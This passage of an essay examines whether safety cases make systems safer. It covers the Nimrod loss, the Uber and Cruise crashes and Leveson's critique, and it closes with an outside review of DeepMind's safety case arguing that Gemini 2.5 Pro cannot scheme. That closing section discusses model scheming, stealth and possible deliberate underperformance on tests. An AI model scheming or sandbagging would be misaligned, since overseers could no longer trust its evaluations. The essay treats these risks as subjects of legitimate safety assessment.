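In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) objects to this whole way of learning. He argues that the EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles remove the boundary between testing and deployment. In his account, type approval never resolves the uncertainty, authorities and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market, and the public become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

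This is hard to dispute as a description, because staged expansion is an experiment and the pedestrians outside the hospital are part of it. Whether running the experiment is wrong depends on the alternative and on the terms on which it is run.

One reply is that the streets are already dangerous, and that keeping the shuttles away leaves people exposed to human drivers, including novices who also learn on public roads. Waymo's record makes this reply stronger than it was a few years ago, but only for Waymo. A new company that has driven 300,000 kilometres cannot use that record as evidence that its own shuttles are safe. Even if a fleet reduces injuries overall, it may injure some people who would otherwise have been unhurt.

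Another reply is that the public have consented through the law, because elected governments, not individual pedestrians, decide whether a new model of lorry can go on sale. But somebody who lives on the shuttle's route cannot withdraw at any time, as a patient who has signed up for a drug trial can. Consent through the law is a reasonable substitute only if voters can find out what they have agreed to, which is difficult when most companies keep their mileage private and regulators are still discussing how much of the in-service reports should be confidential.

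The most practical response is to set rules for stopping the experiment. Burton and McDermid already want companies to define risk indicators and tolerances when a system is deployed, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. But the choice of indicator matters. If the regulator suspends the service after the first injury collision, two shuttles with the highest injury collision rate consistent with the record would have only a 33% chance of triggering the rule within a year. A rule based on missed pedestrians would probably catch a failing detector sooner, and before anyone was hurt.

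A stopping rule fully answers Eriksson only if the permission can also expire. The regulator could have the shuttle's permit expire after three years, so that the operator would have to argue for the service again with the evidence it had gathered. If the operator had gathered too little, the shuttles would stop, even without an accident.

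## Do safety cases make systems safer, and who checks them?

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident.

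### A hazard with a number

Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run onto a hot-air pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the spot, and it had no automatic fire suppression. Designers had created this danger in stages, fitting the pipe in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Nimrod safety case listed the hazard as H73. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The ministry's project team later rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ,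 the defence company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base had no part in it and that very few of them knew it existed.

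Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That belief made the safety case look like paperwork. The 30-year record was also weak evidence of safety, because for much of that time the aircraft was newer, flew fewer demanding missions and lacked the permanent refuelling equipment. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

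The safety case arguably did harm as well as failing to help. Nobody had formally judged the hazard before it, but afterwards people who might have worried could rely on a signed judgement that the hazard was tolerable. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* goes further and interprets the review to mean that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident.

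The Haddon-Cave review still recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, but write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. It also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. British military aviation still uses safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing risks.

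### Two driverless cars

Uber's self-driving division had no safety case when one of its test cars crashed in Tempe in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the division also had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The Board gave the safety driver's inattention as the immediate cause, but also criticised the company's risk assessment and supervision of drivers. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers seldom looked at the recordings from the camera that faced the driver.

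A safety case might well have exposed the problem. Uber's engineers had suppressed emergency braking because they believed an alert driver would step in. A written safety argument would have needed evidence for that belief, and the recordings were the obvious place to look. But a careless author could have cited the drivers' training certificates instead, and a reviewer as careless as the Nimrod's would have accepted them.

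The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about six metres.

Cruise had not published a full safety case, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers had considered a person trapped under the vehicle. This hazard would have been easy to miss because pulling over after a collision normally counts as a safety measure, and authors who list it as a defence have to ask separately when it could hurt someone. A safety case that covered only the first impact might have been sound and still left out this hazard.

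Cruise lost the regulators' trust through its handling of the aftermath. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had played officials a video of the crash the next day without mentioning the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some of the officials from seeing it. The firm found no plan to deceive, but criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November 2024 the company admitted having given federal investigators a false report. Regulators who judge a company by its own evidence depend on it to disclose the most damaging evidence, and a well-built safety argument does not ensure that it will.

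### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of the approach. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe. One of her objections is that people who set out to show that something is true tend to notice what supports it and explain away the rest, another form of confirmation bias. A team whose task is to argue that the shuttle is safe is likely to focus on the 3,995 successes in 4,000 recorded encounters and explain away the other five.

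Leveson's critique extends to the people who check the argument. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised her view that a regulator who is given a safety case adopts its writers' mindset instead of acting as an adversary. Ladkin (2014) asked in reply why, if this bias is such a problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American aviation regulator. Many of those engineers work for the manufacturers. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, weakened this reply, because congressional investigators found that Boeing engineers in this role had failed to pass important information on to the regulator.

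Another objection is that if engineers write the argument after they have finished the design, it cannot improve the design. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) calls it a false premise that safety cases are only ever produced at the end. But in 2025 Hawkins described late safety cases as a real fault of current practice. He added that lateness makes the bias worse, because by then there is pressure to "show the system is safe". Tim Kelly, who helped to develop the GSN notation, called the result the "apologetic safety case", which Haddon-Cave quotes as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."

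Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a danger but disagree about whether anyone can control it. One remedy is to search for defeaters. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is pessimistic and cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias. If so, the people who write a safety case will reduce the bias by searching for defeaters but will not remove it, and somebody else has to search too.

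Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety regime after Piper Alpha and later designed Australia's offshore regulator, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that both countries rely on a regulator who rigorously challenges safety cases, and that Leveson gives this too little attention. He also disputes her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". She gave no source for it, and Wilkinson says that published North Sea data do not support it. But those data start in the late 1990s, several years after the rules changed, so they cannot show that the change improved safety.

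Leveson had also compared safety cases with the detailed rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson finds the comparison unhelpful because one navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, while offshore platforms differ in design and belong to many companies. Driverless vehicles fall between the two. The cars in one company's fleet are nearly identical, but the companies' systems differ and change with every software update, which makes it hard to write one set of detailed rules for all of them.

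### What studies have found

Both sides agree that rigorous evidence is scarce. Disasters are so rare that even a large benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose a region has 250 oil platforms, each with a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of a disaster, and that safety cases halve the risk. Over 20 years, the expected number of disasters falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of having none rises from 37% to 61%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that safety cases work, because that outcome is only about 1.6 times as likely if they halve the risk as it is if they do nothing. Better equipment or a lower oil price could also have changed the risk over the same period.

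Researchers have mostly asked people or read documents instead. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British offshore regime. Wilkinson quotes its finding of good support for the view that the rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were mixed though generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These are perceptions, often of people who had already invested in the system. The remark about structured thinking is the most persuasive because it describes something specific that organisations did.

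NASA commissioned a broader study. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) first described twelve uses of assurance cases, the general term for arguments of this kind, in a range of fields. Two years later they asked what it would mean for such cases to succeed, in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017). Habli and colleagues list the seven claims they extracted, among them these:

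- Assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.

The support for these claims comes entirely from published literature, little of it systematic, and interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. The study therefore documents what experienced people believe about assurance cases, but it could not measure whether the systems had fewer accidents.

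Reviewers can also examine the arguments themselves. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three industrial safety cases and often found it. A typical fallacy would be to conclude that a hazard does not exist because nobody has reported it. Three documents are a small sample, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is bad. Still, these were real safety cases, and errors of logic are among the easier errors to catch because a reader can notice them without test data.

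In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan and colleagues (2016) compared safety-case practice in six British industries. They concluded that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. They also warned that safety cases had sometimes encouraged box-ticking, which is a particular danger where safety management is less mature. This matters for England's rules on health software, which require every hospital to write a safety case whatever its experience. The review does not compare harm to patients with and without safety cases.

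There are almost no controlled experiments. The experiment with 31 master's students that Graydon and Holloway found tested a way of scoring confidence, not whether reviewers find the errors that matter. Researchers could run a more useful test fairly cheaply by planting known flaws in a safety case and giving it to several groups of assessors, some with the raw evidence and some without.

Habli and colleagues sum up the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed GSN, so they have no obvious motive to play the evidence down. They also point out that a safety case costs money that a company could spend on other safety work, so the fair comparison is with an alternative. As an example they outline a study of aircraft software with three options:

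1. a structured safety case in GSN
2. a detailed log of hazards, each rated low or tolerable
3. the usual record of the software's development under the aviation standard DO-178C

Habli and colleagues propose a study to test whether more rigorous safety arguments make systems safer. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well engineers understood the hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. They hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software on a piloted aircraft, but would reduce the number of events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If that is right, the evidence from established industries may understate the value of safety cases for driverless cars. But nobody has run the study, and Habli and colleagues doubt that companies would pay for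 it.

### Who does the checking

Since the case for safety cases leans so heavily on independent challenge, it matters who provides it.

| Who checks | Who usually pays | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues in the company | The company | Nearly everything | They share its goals and assumptions |
| An assessor hired by the company | The company | Whatever the contract covers | They may want the next contract |
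| A type-approval authority or technical service | Largely the manufacturer, through fees | The application, documents and tests | Manufacturers can choose where to apply |
| A regulator supervising operation | Taxpayers or the industry | Whatever the law lets it demand | It may lack staff who understand the system |
| Outside researchers | Grants, or nobody | Whatever the company publishes | They cannot inspect the raw evidence |

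**Conflicts of interest.** Formal independence is not enough, as the Nimrod safety case shows. QinetiQ was a separate company with a duty to advise, but its staff approved work they had not read. The ministry's team also failed, although it was the customer and had every reason to want a safe aircraft. Money alone therefore does not explain the failure, and everyone involved thought they already knew the aircraft was safe.

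Ministry of Defence guidance from 2007 includes the McDermid Square, a simple scheme for deciding how much scrutiny a safety case needs. The scheme calls for more argument, evidence and independence the less familiar the problem and the solution are. Both are unfamiliar for a driverless shuttle in a city, yet UL 4600 allows the assessor to be an employee of the company that built the vehicle.

The clearest recent example of a driverless-car company bringing in an outside assessor is TÜV SÜD's audit of how Waymo writes and manages its safety cases, completed in 2025. Haddon-Cave lists audits of this type among the twelve faults of military safety cases, because they tend to examine process and neglect substance. A witness to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

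The criticism is fair but can be overstated, because an audit of process can catch people who skip the work. The Nimrod team broke its own safety management plan, and an auditor who had simply asked to see QinetiQ's comments on the BAE reports would have discovered that there were none. But a process audit cannot catch a wrong assumption made by a diligent team, such as engineers who never considered that a person might be lying in the road.

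An assessor needs the raw data to check the substance of a safety case, and a sample may not be enough. Suppose the labellers in the shuttle's test overlooked eight people whom the detector also missed. An assessor who relabels a random tenth of the recordings has only a 57% chance of finding any of them. Relabelling half raises the chance to more than 99%. Under a contract that provides only "representative samples", the assessor could therefore miss the problem even if nobody meant to hide it.

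Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check the authenticity of the evidence in AI safety cases, and that a registry store the validated versions. Overseers could then compare systems and trace changes between versions. This would help with Cruise's missing information only if the company had to file its evidence before anything went wrong.

**Expertise.** Writing a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and Kelly observed that the skills for challenging one are too often missing. Wilkinson believes that challenge worked in British and Australian offshore regulation partly because regulators there had higher status and better pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past. Countries that copy the rules without funding the regulator may not get the same results. A regulator that cannot afford a machine-learning specialist,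 for example, will end up checking only that all the documents have been submitted. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulatory culture among the main criticisms of the approach.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

Developers of large language models have even less guidance than car manufacturers, because no detailed standard sets out how to show that a model is safe. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

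DeepMind's researchers argued that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praised the document's clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, and found the researchers unusually open about its possible weaknesses.

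The reviewers then followed Leveson's recommendation and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the top claim, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. "Internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search and Android. The reviewers also could not tell whether the claim covered the bare model or the model with tools and a long-term memory.

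The weakest premise the reviewers found was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from it that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of intuitive reasoning. They countered with two accidents that required no concealment. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

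The CrowdStrike example is strong. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it does not strictly refute the premise, but it shows how quickly an ordinary change can do damage.

The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tests of stealth and awareness, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that it lacks these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed, and real use might give it tools and information that the tests did not. DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), but had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. The reviewers therefore considered the case incomplete and did not assign it a confidence level.

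None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind used the document to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also had little contact with the company, which clarified the top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the missing analysis may exist inside DeepMind.

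The review is more informative about how to check an argument. The six members first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that they would not all follow the first person to speak. They recommend that reviewers work out how a system could cause harm before they look at the developer's answer. Two members also weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable but could not use its output directly.

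Separate readings also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws all the reviewers missed, by a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. If they worked independently and all flaws were equally easy to spot, there would be about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 flaws in total. The two reviewers have found 16 between them, so about four would remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that one expert overlooks is often hard for another to see.

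The six reviewers had no second team to compare themselves with, so nobody knows whether other experts would have reached the same verdict. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used, and had an interest in its success. Their evidence for the value of outside review is the list of problems they found, but they did not measure whether fixing those problems would prevent harm.

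One round of review took three months and about four person-months of work, and several of the reviewers were new to safety cases. That is little work compared with developing a model or a robotaxi. But a company that updates its software every month would release three more versions in that time, so the reviewers would be assessing software it had already replaced. The reviewers leave open for later work whether outsiders can be faster or should join during development.
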